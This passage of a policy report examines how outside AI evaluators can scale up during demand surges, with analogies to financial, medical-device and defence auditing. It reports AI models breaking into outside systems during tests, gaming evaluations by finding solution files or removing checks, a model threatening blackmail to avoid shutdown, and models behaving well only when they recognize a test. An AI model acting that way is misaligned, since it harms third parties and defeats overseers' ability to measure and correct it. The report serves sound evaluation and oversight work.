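A successful test can produce something as dangerous as the model, such as a working jailbreak or a method for evading DNA screening. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours, under a disclosure plan both sides have agreed on.

That deadline should also cover accidents. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday, July 24, and told Irregular and the affected organizations on Monday, July 27. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident. If everyone had been required to pass on such news within 24 hours, OpenAI could have had a warning by July 26. UK AISI detected its incident on July 28 and told OpenAI on August 3. During a surge, several other teams could run a faulty test in a week.

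Companies may also disagree about what deserves a public report. Engadget reported that Google told the Wall Street Journal its May incidents did not need one because they had caused no harm to the companies involved. But other developers were using the same supplier, and an early public warning would have given them a reason to check. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular's account omitted the total number of incidents. A developer could reasonably make a full count a condition of further work. OpenAI published Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra about a month after disclosing the incident, so the episode did not end their relationship.

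For a biology finding, the evaluator can usually publish the score and its significance without the method. The full answer should stay on the developer's servers, where a few named people can read it. The confidentiality agreement also needs an exception that lets the evaluator warn a named government office about a serious danger. Without one, an evaluator who thinks a developer is ignoring a finding must either stay silent or break the contract.

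On August 7, when OpenAI announced its alarm about Astra, it promised to give outside testers recommended security controls for high-risk work. Evaluators can adopt such controls much faster if they receive them before they get the model.

### A specialist needed tomorrow

Suppose a developer finds on Monday evening that its new model may be able to design a dangerous virus. The developer wants a university virologist to start checking this on Tuesday. She is the best person for the job, but she has no clearance and has never worked with the company.

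**Clearing people in advance** doesn't help her, but it would help the developer if another virologist were already cleared. If each specialist has a 30% chance of being free tomorrow, the developer needs nine cleared virologists for a 95% chance that at least one is free. It would need another nine for every other specialty it might call on, and more if emergencies at several companies keep the same people busy. Advance clearance makes sense for the few fields where developers already expect trouble, and it is the only practical way to have people ready for classified tests.

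**Provisional access by tier** would let her start with limited access and get more as the checks come back. By Tuesday morning, the developer could confirm her identity, call two people who know her work and have her sign a standard confidentiality agreement. She could then write test questions and try the version of the model with all its safeguards. But she would have to wait for access to the version without refusals, and the alarm is about what that version can do.

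**Working on the developer's premises** would give her more access. She could use the version without refusals on a company computer, with a vetted evaluator beside her and without her own phone or laptop. She could realistically start within a day, since the investigators of the Hugging Face attack began work at OpenAI on the evening the two sides agreed on terms.

The main weakness of on-site work is that a visiting virologist will remember what she reads. This matters less than it would for a novice because she already knows the field, and her supervisor can stop the session if the answers go beyond what she needs to see. She would also depend on the developer for her computer and schedule, which would make her work less independent. Each visitor also takes up a staff member's time, so a developer could probably host a handful of people this way but not 50.

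| Approach | What she can do on Tuesday | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing people in advance | Nothing | She was not on the list |
| Provisional access by tier | Write questions, test the safeguarded version | The version without refusals |
| Work on the developer's premises | Test the version without refusals, under supervision | Independence, and room for many people |

The best plan for Tuesday is to bring her to the premises on provisional terms. If she isn't a US citizen or permanent resident, a lawyer must check the export rules first, which could take the whole day. In the meantime, a vetted evaluator could ask her general questions by phone without showing her anything from the model. This also works for classified tests, as long as the questions reveal nothing secret.

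On-site work is less of an advantage for an urgent hacking test. The developer would control the network and could monitor it, but OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from OpenAI's own tests. The developer's environment therefore needs the same containment checks as Irregular's.

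## Keeping evaluations reliable under heavy demand

A vetted evaluator with a sealed test environment can still get the wrong answer, especially when several developers want results in the same week. A result is reliable if the evaluation measures what it is supposed to measure (validity), another team with the same model and instructions would get the same result (reproducibility), and the evaluators claim no more than they tested (honesty about scope). An evaluation can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a faulty test can be reproducible because everyone who runs it gets the same wrong score.

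### What haste damages

Checking that an evaluation is valid requires reading what the model did, and hurried teams skip this step. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists several ways a model can score well without doing the task. It can look up the answers online, find a solution file left in the test environment, or remove a check it keeps failing. The score then measures how well the model finds loopholes. A score can also be too low because the provider is running a compressed copy of the model, or one that can handle less text at a time.

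Evaluators need detailed records to reproduce their results. The network, which brings together government institutes from nine countries and the EU, advises them to keep the full logs and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every setting. A team that changes a prompt without recording it may be unable to repeat its own result. Agents make results harder to reproduce because tools and other agents add sources of variation, as Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR. Outsiders often can't repeat a test at all. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz points out that nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered, reproduced or verified the 2026 incidents in which models broke into other organizations' systems.

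When people shorten or quote a report, they often drop the limits on what its findings show. In July 2025, UK AISI criticized many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and leading to exaggerated claims. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and closed off the model's other options one by one. The test showed what the model could do under pressure, but most news coverage left out how hard the researchers had pushed it.

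### What AEF-1 requires

Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and colleagues wrote AEF-1 for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, groups its own compliance under five headings.

| Requirement | How SecureBio meets it | What a surge threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Asks for a model close to the launch version and one without safeguards; reports any access that was too limited | Time |
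| Minimal conflicts of interest | Accepts no payment tied to results and no control by developers; discloses other ties | Checks on people who join at the last minute |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its methods and writes its own analysis | Freedom to follow up a surprise |
| Transparent methods and results | Lists the tests, tools, settings, model versions and dates of access | Complete records |
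| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and trade secrets; states whether this affects the conclusions | Careful decisions about what is dangerous |

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes the access requirement in more detail. Evaluators must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally also examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. Autonomy covers the evaluation's scope, its methods and the presentation of its results.

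An evaluator given four days can't extend the deadline, but it can tell readers that four days were too few. If other evaluators apply AEF-1 as SecureBio does, the standard will help readers see when an evaluation was rushed, but it won't prevent rushed evaluations. AEF-1 deals with the conditions in which evaluators work, so a team could meet every requirement and still choose a test that measures the wrong thing.

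AEF-1's independence rules have drawn the sharpest criticism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that AEF-1 is too lenient about family and friends, and that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his example, a man starts a developer with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to found an evaluation organization. Their father, whose charity funds the evaluator, has been asked to invest in the developer. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

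Conflicts of interest from recent employment matter most in a surge, because people who have just left a developer are often the quickest to become useful. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves between industry and auditing in either direction, but a strict rule would exclude some of the few people who could start immediately. A reasonable compromise is to let them run tests if they fully disclose their ties, and have someone without such ties write the conclusions. Nobody should evaluate a company while considering a job offer from it.

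Adan and colleagues see a different limit in AEF-1, which assumes that an evaluator already has enough access to be assessed. They examined three joint testing exercises by the international network. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labeling data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. A developer that asks outside specialists to write questions and then runs the tests itself creates the same division of work. The developer gains their expertise, but they can't check the result by repeating the test.

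### SecureBio's additional practices

SecureBio keeps a holdout set, a group of test tasks that it doesn't share outside the organization. It regularly compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on the rest. If a model does much better on the tasks that others have seen, it may have trained on them.

A small holdout set can reveal only a large leak. If a model solves 80% of 200 shared tasks and 60% of 50 held-out ones, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 35 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If it solves 70% of the held-out tasks, the interval runs from about −4 to 24 points, and the gap could be due to chance. The holdout set would need almost 120 tasks for the interval around a ten-point gap to exclude zero. Evaluators also have to check beforehand that the shared and held-out tasks are equally difficult, which they can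 do by testing older models on both.

SecureBio also puts canary strings in its tests, which are unique pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find and that developers can use to filter the tests out of their training data. When SecureBio runs private tests for a developer, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary scores, so the developer can't work on individual tasks. Its contracts forbid developers to train on any part of the tests.

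Most of this takes little effort during the evaluation if the evaluator has prepared it in advance. Giving the developer the shared tasks and their solutions may spoil the test for every later model. Evaluators are tempted to do so in a surge because the developer's staff could then help with debugging, which may save a day.

SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where public disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its mind.

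### Which assurance level a rushed audit can reach

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit supports. At AAL-1, auditors spend limited time on a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, they would check continuously and could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

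A rushed engagement can reach AAL-1 at best. Many would not reach even that, because a few days of questioning a model without internal records or access to staff is an evaluation, not an audit. A team starting from scratch would not have time to reach AAL-2. METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic to assess one broad question about the speed of the company's research. An auditor who had already completed an AAL-2 audit of a company could probably update part of it in a week, which is a good reason to complete these audits before an emergency.

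A developer can truthfully advertise that outsiders "audited" its model after either a week at AAL-1 or several months at AAL-2. Printing the level next to the claim would show readers which kind of audit it was.

### Guidance on running and reporting tests

The international network's guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing automated capability tests. It is practical for that work, but it leaves out red-teaming, safeguard testing, tests of how a model tends to behave and most questions specific to agents, so it covers only part of what a developer is likely to need after an alarm.

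Its most useful warning about elicitation is that evaluators should not choose their prompts and settings on the same questions they use for the final score. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts on 50 questions, with a model whose true success rate is 50%. If luck varied independently from prompt to prompt, the best of the 20 would score about 63%. The error would probably be smaller in practice because the team tests every prompt on the same questions, but another team would still tend to get a lower score.

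The network suggests dividing the questions into three sets. Evaluators look closely at two to five questions to see how the model behaves, use 70–80% of the total for tuning, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. This split makes the final score less precise because it rests on fewer questions. With 100 questions, the final set might contain 25, and a score of 60% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 77%. The network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that a team with many questions can tune on a smaller share. A team short on time could do most of its tuning on earlier models, though a new model may need different prompts to show its full ability.

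The guidance also recommends running small trials before the full test and checking automated judges against human scoring. It defines preregistration as writing, reviewing and approving the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, before the team starts setting up the model. Even in an emergency, the team can do this while it waits for access. Preregistration also makes it harder to drop an awkward test later without explanation.

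*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard that so far applies to tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It is meant to help developers present their results clearly and to help outsiders judge whether a report contains enough detail. AEF-1 complements it by covering the conditions under which an outside evaluator works. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR staff contributed to both standards.

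ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives similar advice from Canada's AI safety institute. The institute says evaluators should describe their methods, the exact system they tested, and the uncertainty and possible errors in their results, but withhold details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. A reporting template can make reports quicker to write, and its empty boxes help a tired evaluator see what is still missing, but filling them in doesn't ensure that the contents are true.

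### Controls that fit a short window

The network concedes that it doesn't yet know which of its recommendations evaluators with few resources should put first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes initial advice from INESIA, the French institute. INESIA suggests that evaluators first ask what decision their work will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper where they see a signal. For a surge, six controls seem worth the effort.

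Evaluations are more reliable when the tests are built and calibrated before demand rises. Calibrating a test means running it on models and people whose ability is already known, so that evaluators can interpret a new score, such as 40%, as soon as they get it. Calibration also shows whether the test has become too easy to distinguish between the best models. NIST (2026) has launched a program that tests volunteered models on hidden data in a sealed environment, with common scoring. The program is at an early stage, but a permanent facility like this could take over routine tests while specialists work on the urgent concern.

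The evaluator decides in advance on a fixed minimum set of tests that every model must take, however short the testing window. If the set takes three people two days, a four-day window leaves them two days to follow up on surprising results. With less than two days, the evaluator should decline to give an overall conclusion. A fixed set allows comparison between models, but developers will learn what is in it, so evaluators need to replace some of the tasks regularly.

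A second reviewer, who did not run the tests, should compare each claim in the draft with the transcripts behind it. The earlier group of 12 evaluators could produce 20 four-day reports a month, or about 18 if a reviewer spent a day on each. If one report in ten contains a serious error and the reviewer catches 60% of these errors, the expected number of reports with an undetected serious error falls from two a month to fewer than one. The review would be worth the lost reports even if the reviewer caught only half as many errors.

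**Duplicate testing of a sample.** A second team repeats a random sample of the tests with its own set-up. If it repeats 50 of 500 tasks and gets a different result on five, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 3% and 22%. A sample this size can expose a badly broken test harness, but not a subtle fault. The second team needs its own access to the model, because rescoring the first team's transcripts would carry over any mistakes in how that team ran the model.

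An evaluation report should state the limits of its scope by naming the version, the safeguards, the tools and the questions the team did not try to answer. It should also allow "insufficient evidence" as a conclusion. Financial auditors can similarly issue a disclaimer of opinion when a client's records do not support a verdict. Without that option, an evaluator who ran out of time may feel pushed to report "no serious problems found", which readers will take as reassurance.

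**Follow-up after release.** Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it or its users' behaviour changes. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one stops being true. A four-day report could therefore expire after 30 days unless the evaluator completes the longer tests. The developer has to agree to this before launch, because it has much less reason to provide access afterwards.

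### Estimating what two teams missed

When two teams search the same model for flaws separately, the overlap between their findings can also be used to estimate how many flaws both teams missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population.

If team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, with six in common, then team B has found half of team A's flaws. If team B is equally good at finding all the others, its 10 flaws are also half of the total, which must be about 20. Together the teams found 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6), so they probably missed about four. In general, if the teams find *a* and *b* flaws and share *m*, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*.

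| Flaws in common | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 13 | 13.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 19 | 40 | 21 |
| 1 | 21 | 120 | 99 |

Low overlap between teams' findings suggests that many flaws remain undiscovered, even though the teams have found more distinct flaws between them. The estimates are rough, especially at the bottom of the table, where one more shared flaw would cut the estimated total from 120 to 60. Even with six shared flaws, an approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 16, the number already found, to about 25.

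The calculation rests on four assumptions:

1. Both teams test the same version of the model, and the developer fixes nothing between their tests.
2. The teams can tell when they have found the same flaw.
3. They work separately, without sharing ideas or dividing up the subject.
4. Each team is equally likely to find any of the flaws.

The last assumption is almost always false, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has ten easy flaws, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 12 flaws, and 8.4 of these are found by both, so the formula estimates a total of about 17. That implies the teams missed only one or two flaws, when they missed about 24. The estimate is too low because the overlap comes mostly from easy flaws and reveals very little about the hard ones.

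Teams with similar training and favourite methods also look in the same places, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate becomes too high if the teams divide the subject between them, or if the developer repairs some flaws before the second team starts, because both reduce the overlap. A low overlap between teams that searched the same areas is therefore a serious warning that many flaws remain, but a high overlap is only weak evidence that few do.

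Running two teams duplicates some effort. In the first example, the teams' 22 findings included only 16 different flaws. A developer with four experts and four days could have the experts work in two pairs for the first two days, compare the pairs' lists, and then put all four experts on the areas where the lists differ most. The estimate of remaining flaws would help the developer decide whether to ask for more time, but it would be a poor basis for announcing that only four flaws remain.

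### Models that recognize tests

A second team doesn't help if the model recognizes tests and behaves well for both teams, a problem that Apollo Research (2026) calls evaluation awareness. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and never misbehaves in those runs. After 300 clean runs, a tester who ignores this would conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. But only about 30 of the runs show how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real, so the upper limit should be about 10%.

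Evaluators can read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and the international network asks them to report what they see. The network warns that a model may recognize a test without writing that down, and that measuring unspoken awareness is an open research problem. More realistic tests also help, since the usual clues are artificial names, tidy files and problems that arrive too conveniently. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to show that results apply much beyond the tested settings.

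Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have deeper access, including to models' internal workings, where they could look for signs of test awareness that don't appear in a model's text. The think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that outside evaluators currently lack both the time and the access to test for the problem rigorously. It also recommends that developers keep models' reasoning readable. An evaluator can't arrange deeper access or readable reasoning in a week, but a rushed report on a model's behaviour should at least state how often the model mentioned being tested and whether it behaved differently when it did.

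A test of harmful knowledge is less affected by this problem, because a correct answer shows that the model has the knowledge, even if it detects that it is being tested. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, since the model could be withholding the correct answer.

### Is a weak evaluation worse than none?

Some critics would rather have no evaluation than a hurried one. They argue that customers, officials and journalists will be reassured that an outside body tested the model, even though the test could not have found the flaws that matter. The developer can cite the test when anyone asks for a better one, and the evaluator's reputation makes the result more persuasive than the evidence justifies.

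The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the US government's confidential evaluations give people who worry about AI risks no real assurance. They also leave room for suspicion that a company passed because of its political connections.

Whether the critics are right depends partly on how customers react to a clean result. Suppose 30 of 100 models have a serious problem. Without outside evaluation, customers can't tell which ones, and they take extra precautions with half of all models, so they use 15 bad models without extra precautions. Now suppose a weak evaluation finds six of the 30 problems and the developers fix them. The other 24 bad models pass. If customers remain as careful as before, they use 12 bad models without extra precautions, three fewer than with no evaluation. If they see the clean result and take extra precautions with only a quarter of the models that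 pass, the number rises to 18.

The weak evaluation breaks even if customers take precautions with 37.5% of the models that pass, and does net harm if they take precautions with fewer. In this example, an evaluation that found more than half of the problems could not do net harm, even if customers dropped every precaution.

Short tests still find real failures, as UK AISI showed in six hours of attacks on GPT-5.5, and developers can fix what evaluators find. Without outside tests, the public has only the developer's word, and many people will trust it and take less care. In the example, customers were careful half the time when there was no evaluation, but a developer's confident announcement might already have lowered that figure. If so, a weak evaluation would add much less false assurance.

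The case for an evaluation as short as SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra is much weaker when the evaluation finds nothing. A weak evaluation is still usually worth doing if the people who will rely on it can see how weak it is. It can be worse than none if the developer publishes only a sentence saying that independent experts tested the model. Evaluators can partly prevent this by requiring any developer that cites a clean result to state the testing time and the main untested risks in the same paragraph, and by refusing the use of their name when they could not finish the minimum set of tests.

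## What limits the speed of expansion

An evaluator that insists on a minimum set of tests and a second reviewer has to turn some work away when demand surges. To accept more, it needs trained staff, access to models, computing power, suitable tests, secure workplaces and senior reviewers. Every evaluation uses all six, so the scarcest one determines how many evaluations the organization can finish.

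### The smallest input

The table shows how many evaluations a month each input would support at an imaginary organization, and what happens when some inputs double.

| Input | At the start | Twice the staff | Twice the reviewers | Twice the reviewers and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Model access | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Computing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Suitable tests | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
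| Secure workplaces | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Senior reviewers | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| **Evaluations finished** | **4** | **4** | **6** | **8** |

The organization has enough staff to run 12 evaluations but finishes four, because its senior reviewers can check only four. If it doubles that staff but not the reviewers, it pays twice the wages and still finishes four. If it doubles the reviewers instead, it finishes six, because it has enough model access for only six.

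In practice, inputs can partly substitute for one another. An organization with idle testers can promote the most experienced ones to reviewer, and automation lets each tester do more. But inputs also vary from month to month, which lowers average output. Suppose model access and reviewers' time each allow six evaluations in half of months and two in the rest, independently of each other. Each input allows four on average, but both allow six in only a quarter of months, so the organization averages three evaluations a month.

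### From the first call to the first result

Monthly output is a poor guide to how soon a developer will get results. If 12 teams each need 20 working days for an evaluation, they finish 12 a month, and the first results arrive on day 20. Adding another 12 teams would double the output, but the first results would arrive no sooner. A developer with a launch date needs to shorten the sequence of steps that can't be done in parallel.

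This sample calendar is for a narrow evaluation of one kind of risk. The durations are rough estimates in working days.

| Step | Starting from nothing | Prepared | What the two sides can do in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 8 | ½ | Everything except a one-page order |
| Vetting and containment check | 5 | ½ | Vet the people, but repeat the containment check |
| Building and calibrating tests | 15 | 0 | All of it, for known risks |
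| Connecting the model | 2 | 1 | Get the harness working on an earlier model |
| Elicitation | 2 | 2 | Very little without the model |
| Test runs | 3 | 3 | Reserve the computing |
| Reading transcripts and debugging | 2 | 2 | Very little |
| Second review | 1 | 1 | Reserve the reviewer |
| Developer's comments and report | 2 | 1 | Agree on a deadline and a template |
| **Total** | **40** | **11** | |

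An unprepared evaluator can cut the total from 40 days to 27 by building its tests while the lawyers negotiate and the developer vets the evaluator's staff. Doubling the staff might halve the time spent reading transcripts, which would bring the prepared evaluator's report forward by one day.

The prepared evaluator needs 11 days, ten of them after the developer provides the model. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, which would have been too few even on this optimistic schedule.

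The developer could provide access earlier. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some evaluators argue for testing during training instead of just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. Earlier access would also let evaluators connect the model and do most of the elicitation before the final version exists, which would shorten the schedule by up to three days. They would still have to repeat some tests, because the final version may behave differently.

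### Why recruits can lower output at first

Suppose a team hires six people. In the first month, each does 0.3 of an expert's work and takes up 0.4 of an expert's time in training and supervision. Together they do the work of 1.8 experts but take up the time of 2.4, so the team's output falls by the equivalent of 0.6 of an expert.

If every month each recruit does 0.1 more of an expert's work and needs 0.05 less of an expert's time, the team makes up the work it lost in the third month.

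| Month | Work per recruit | Expert time per recruit | Net effect of six recruits | Running total in expert-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.35 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +1.2 | +0.9 |

A four-week surge ends before recruits contribute enough work to make up for the time spent training them. Output falls much more if senior reviewers do the training. If four senior reviewers can each check one evaluation a month and training takes up the time of 2.4 of them, the organization can finish only 1.6 evaluations that month instead of four.

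Giving recruits narrower jobs helps capacity grow faster. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors in tiers and letting unaccredited people do limited work, such as technical analysis. They also suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, who already have many of the skills and could use the income. If a recruit with one narrow task does 0.2 of an expert's work but takes up 0.1 of an expert's time, the net gain is 0.1, so six recruits add 0.6 of an expert from the start.

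Fast growth is possible over a year. According to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025 and could then run several large projects in parallel. But if all the recruits had arrived on the same day and matched the table's figures for the first month, each existing employee would have had two to train, and the team's output would at first have fallen by a fifth.

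SecureBio has a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which helps it plan ahead and hire. It also licenses its tests to several leading developers, which brings in income and lets the developers run the tests themselves. But SecureBio also has a contract with CAISI and takes part in one with the EU AI Office. If a dangerous model alarmed its developer and both governments in the same week, all three might call on the same biologists. Anyone adding up the emergency capacity of companies and governments could easily count those biologists three times.

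Hiring is expensive. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the $71 million METR raised would pay for about 40 people for five years, before computing and other costs. The slow start of the US Tech Force suggests that pay may not be the only obstacle.

### Access, computing and tests

Evaluators told Axios that they often share a single connection to an unreleased model with other testers. The developer limits the number of requests on that connection, so the testers quickly reach the cap and can't run large tests before the release.

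Suppose a test consists of 500 runs of two million tokens each, a billion tokens in all, and the connection handles ten million tokens an hour. One evaluator using it day and night would need 100 hours, or slightly more than four days. If five evaluators each run the test and share the connection equally, each would need almost three weeks. Hiring more staff would not shorten this time. The developer could raise the limit, but it would have to take the computing power from its own research or its customers.

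Computing also costs more as tests get longer. In METR's investigation at OpenAI, computing cost far more than three people's wages for the same period.

Suitable tests are becoming harder to supply because existing ones become too easy as models improve. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking". A test can't be used to compare models that all score 95%, and the companies may have trained their models on it. An organization with enough tests for nine evaluations a month would have enough for only six if a third of them became too easy.

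Replacing tests can be very expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1–2 million. EquiStamp would have to replace each one once someone published it, because models could then look it up.

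One leading AI company told Canal not to worry, since its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but it would mean testing the model's ability by letting it attack real systems.

With enough money, organisations can set up secure workplaces fairly quickly, unless the work is classified and staff need clearances. Developing senior reviewers takes much longer, as the US defence industry has found.

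### Company auditors after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires listed companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep their accounts accurate. It also requires outside auditors to report on those controls, which added a lot of work for each client.

*PCAOB Cites Enormous Challenges of 404* (2005) reports that in 2005 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to regulate auditors, found too few people with experience of designing and testing controls, and too little time. Companies that had neglected their control systems worsened these shortages because they had to repair the systems first. An AI developer with incomplete logs would similarly slow down its auditors.

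Small companies paid the most for audits relative to their revenue. IAS Plus' *US GAO report on SOx impact on small public companies* (2006) summarizes figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Among companies that had implemented Section 404, those worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid $0.13. At the small-company median, a company with $50 million in revenue would have paid about $570,000.

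Many small companies moved from the largest audit firms to smaller ones, but GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* concluded in 2008 that the growth of smaller firms was unlikely to reduce the largest firms' dominance among large clients. New AI evaluators may likewise find work with smaller developers long before they can audit OpenAI or Google.

Regulators reduced the pressure by letting smaller companies wait. GAO reported in 2006 that these companies would begin complying with Section 404 in 2007, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest from the auditor's part. Regulators, companies, auditors and investors told GAO that the law had nonetheless significantly improved investors' protection and confidence.

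The comparison is too optimistic for AI for two reasons. The United States already had a large accounting profession, whose members needed extra training but did not have to learn auditing from scratch. The law also already required listed companies to have an audit, so they could not skip it when auditors were busy.

### Medical-device certifiers in the EU

In the EU, manufacturers need a certificate from a "notified body" before they can sell most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. Notified bodies are organizations that governments have authorized to check devices and their manufacturers. Stricter rules took effect in 2021, and manufacturers had to get new certificates for many devices already on sale.

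The number of authorized EU medical device certifiers grew from 18 in 2020 to 50 in 2024, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025), but at first they could not keep up with applications. *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, November 2022) reported more than four pending applications for every completed one, with over 17,000 old certificates due to expire by the end of 2024. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadline for many older devices to 2027 or 2028.

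By February 2026, medical device certifiers had received about 32,900 applications under the new rules and issued about 18,000 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). Most certifiers still needed 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer's quality system, and often longer if they also had to certify a product.

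A shortage of certifiers no longer seems to be the main cause of the delay. In an earlier round of the survey, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 92% of certifiers were accepting new clients at the end of 2025. The same share reported that manufacturers were asking to submit their technical documents late. By February, only 14 of 52 certifiers said more than half of their submissions were complete. Certifiers had refused just 30 applications for lack of resources, although that figure excludes manufacturers they discouraged from applying.

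IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that manufacturers accounted for 58% of certification time in 2025 and certifiers for 42%. If a certificate takes 18 months, the certifier's share is about seven and a half months. If certifiers worked twice as fast, the certificate would still take more than 14 months, because the manufacturer's part would not change.

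Growth has also slowed. Team-NB's running total of certificates doubled to 11,292 in 2024 and rose by 45% to 16,453 in 2025, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, so its members added about 5,600 in 2024 and 5,200 in 2025. Certifiers' assessment staff, at 4,897 full-time equivalents, barely grew in the second half of 2025. The certifiers hired more employees but used fewer outside contractors.

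The average EU device certifier has about 92 assessment staff, nearly as many as UK AISI's whole technical team. But EU certifiers serve more than 13,000 clients, while AI evaluators serve only a handful of leading developers. Device makers also have a strong reason to cooperate eventually because they can't sell without a certificate, whereas an AI developer can often wait until the launch date and release the model anyway.

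### Cybersecurity assessors for US defence

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program was meant to require outside assessments of how well many defence contractors protect sensitive information. Assessors would check 110 security requirements, and a certificate would normally last three years.

According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the defense contractor cybersecurity program had 92 authorized assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. Another 14 organizations had passed the government's check and were waiting for authorization, and 14 more were waiting for the check. Only 290 of the assessors had qualified as leads, which takes at least five years of cybersecurity experience, five of management and three of assessment or auditing. AI evaluation barely existed five years ago, so an equally strict experience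 requirement would leave the field with very few senior reviewers.

ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* reports that about 80,000 contractors needed this level of certification. Renewing their certificates every three years would take almost 27,000 assessments a year. If each assessment occupied a lead assessor for two weeks, the 290 leads could do about 7,000 a year, and the program would need around 1,100 leads to do them all.

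GAO found that the Pentagon had not evaluated the risk of having too few assessors. Officials planned to waive the requirement where necessary, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose. Updating the training for new security standards could also take up to a year.

The Defense Department's inspector general examined 11 assessment organizations and found that officials had authorized them without verifying that they met every requirement. Two of the organizations had not signed the required agreements and codes of conduct (Shaw 2026, *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses In Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks*).

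On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended its CMMC requirement for outside cybersecurity assessments, four months before they were due to become widespread (*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). The official memo cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said "the math just simply doesn't math", with about 100,000 companies heading for roughly 100 assessment organizations, ComplianceHub.wiki reported.

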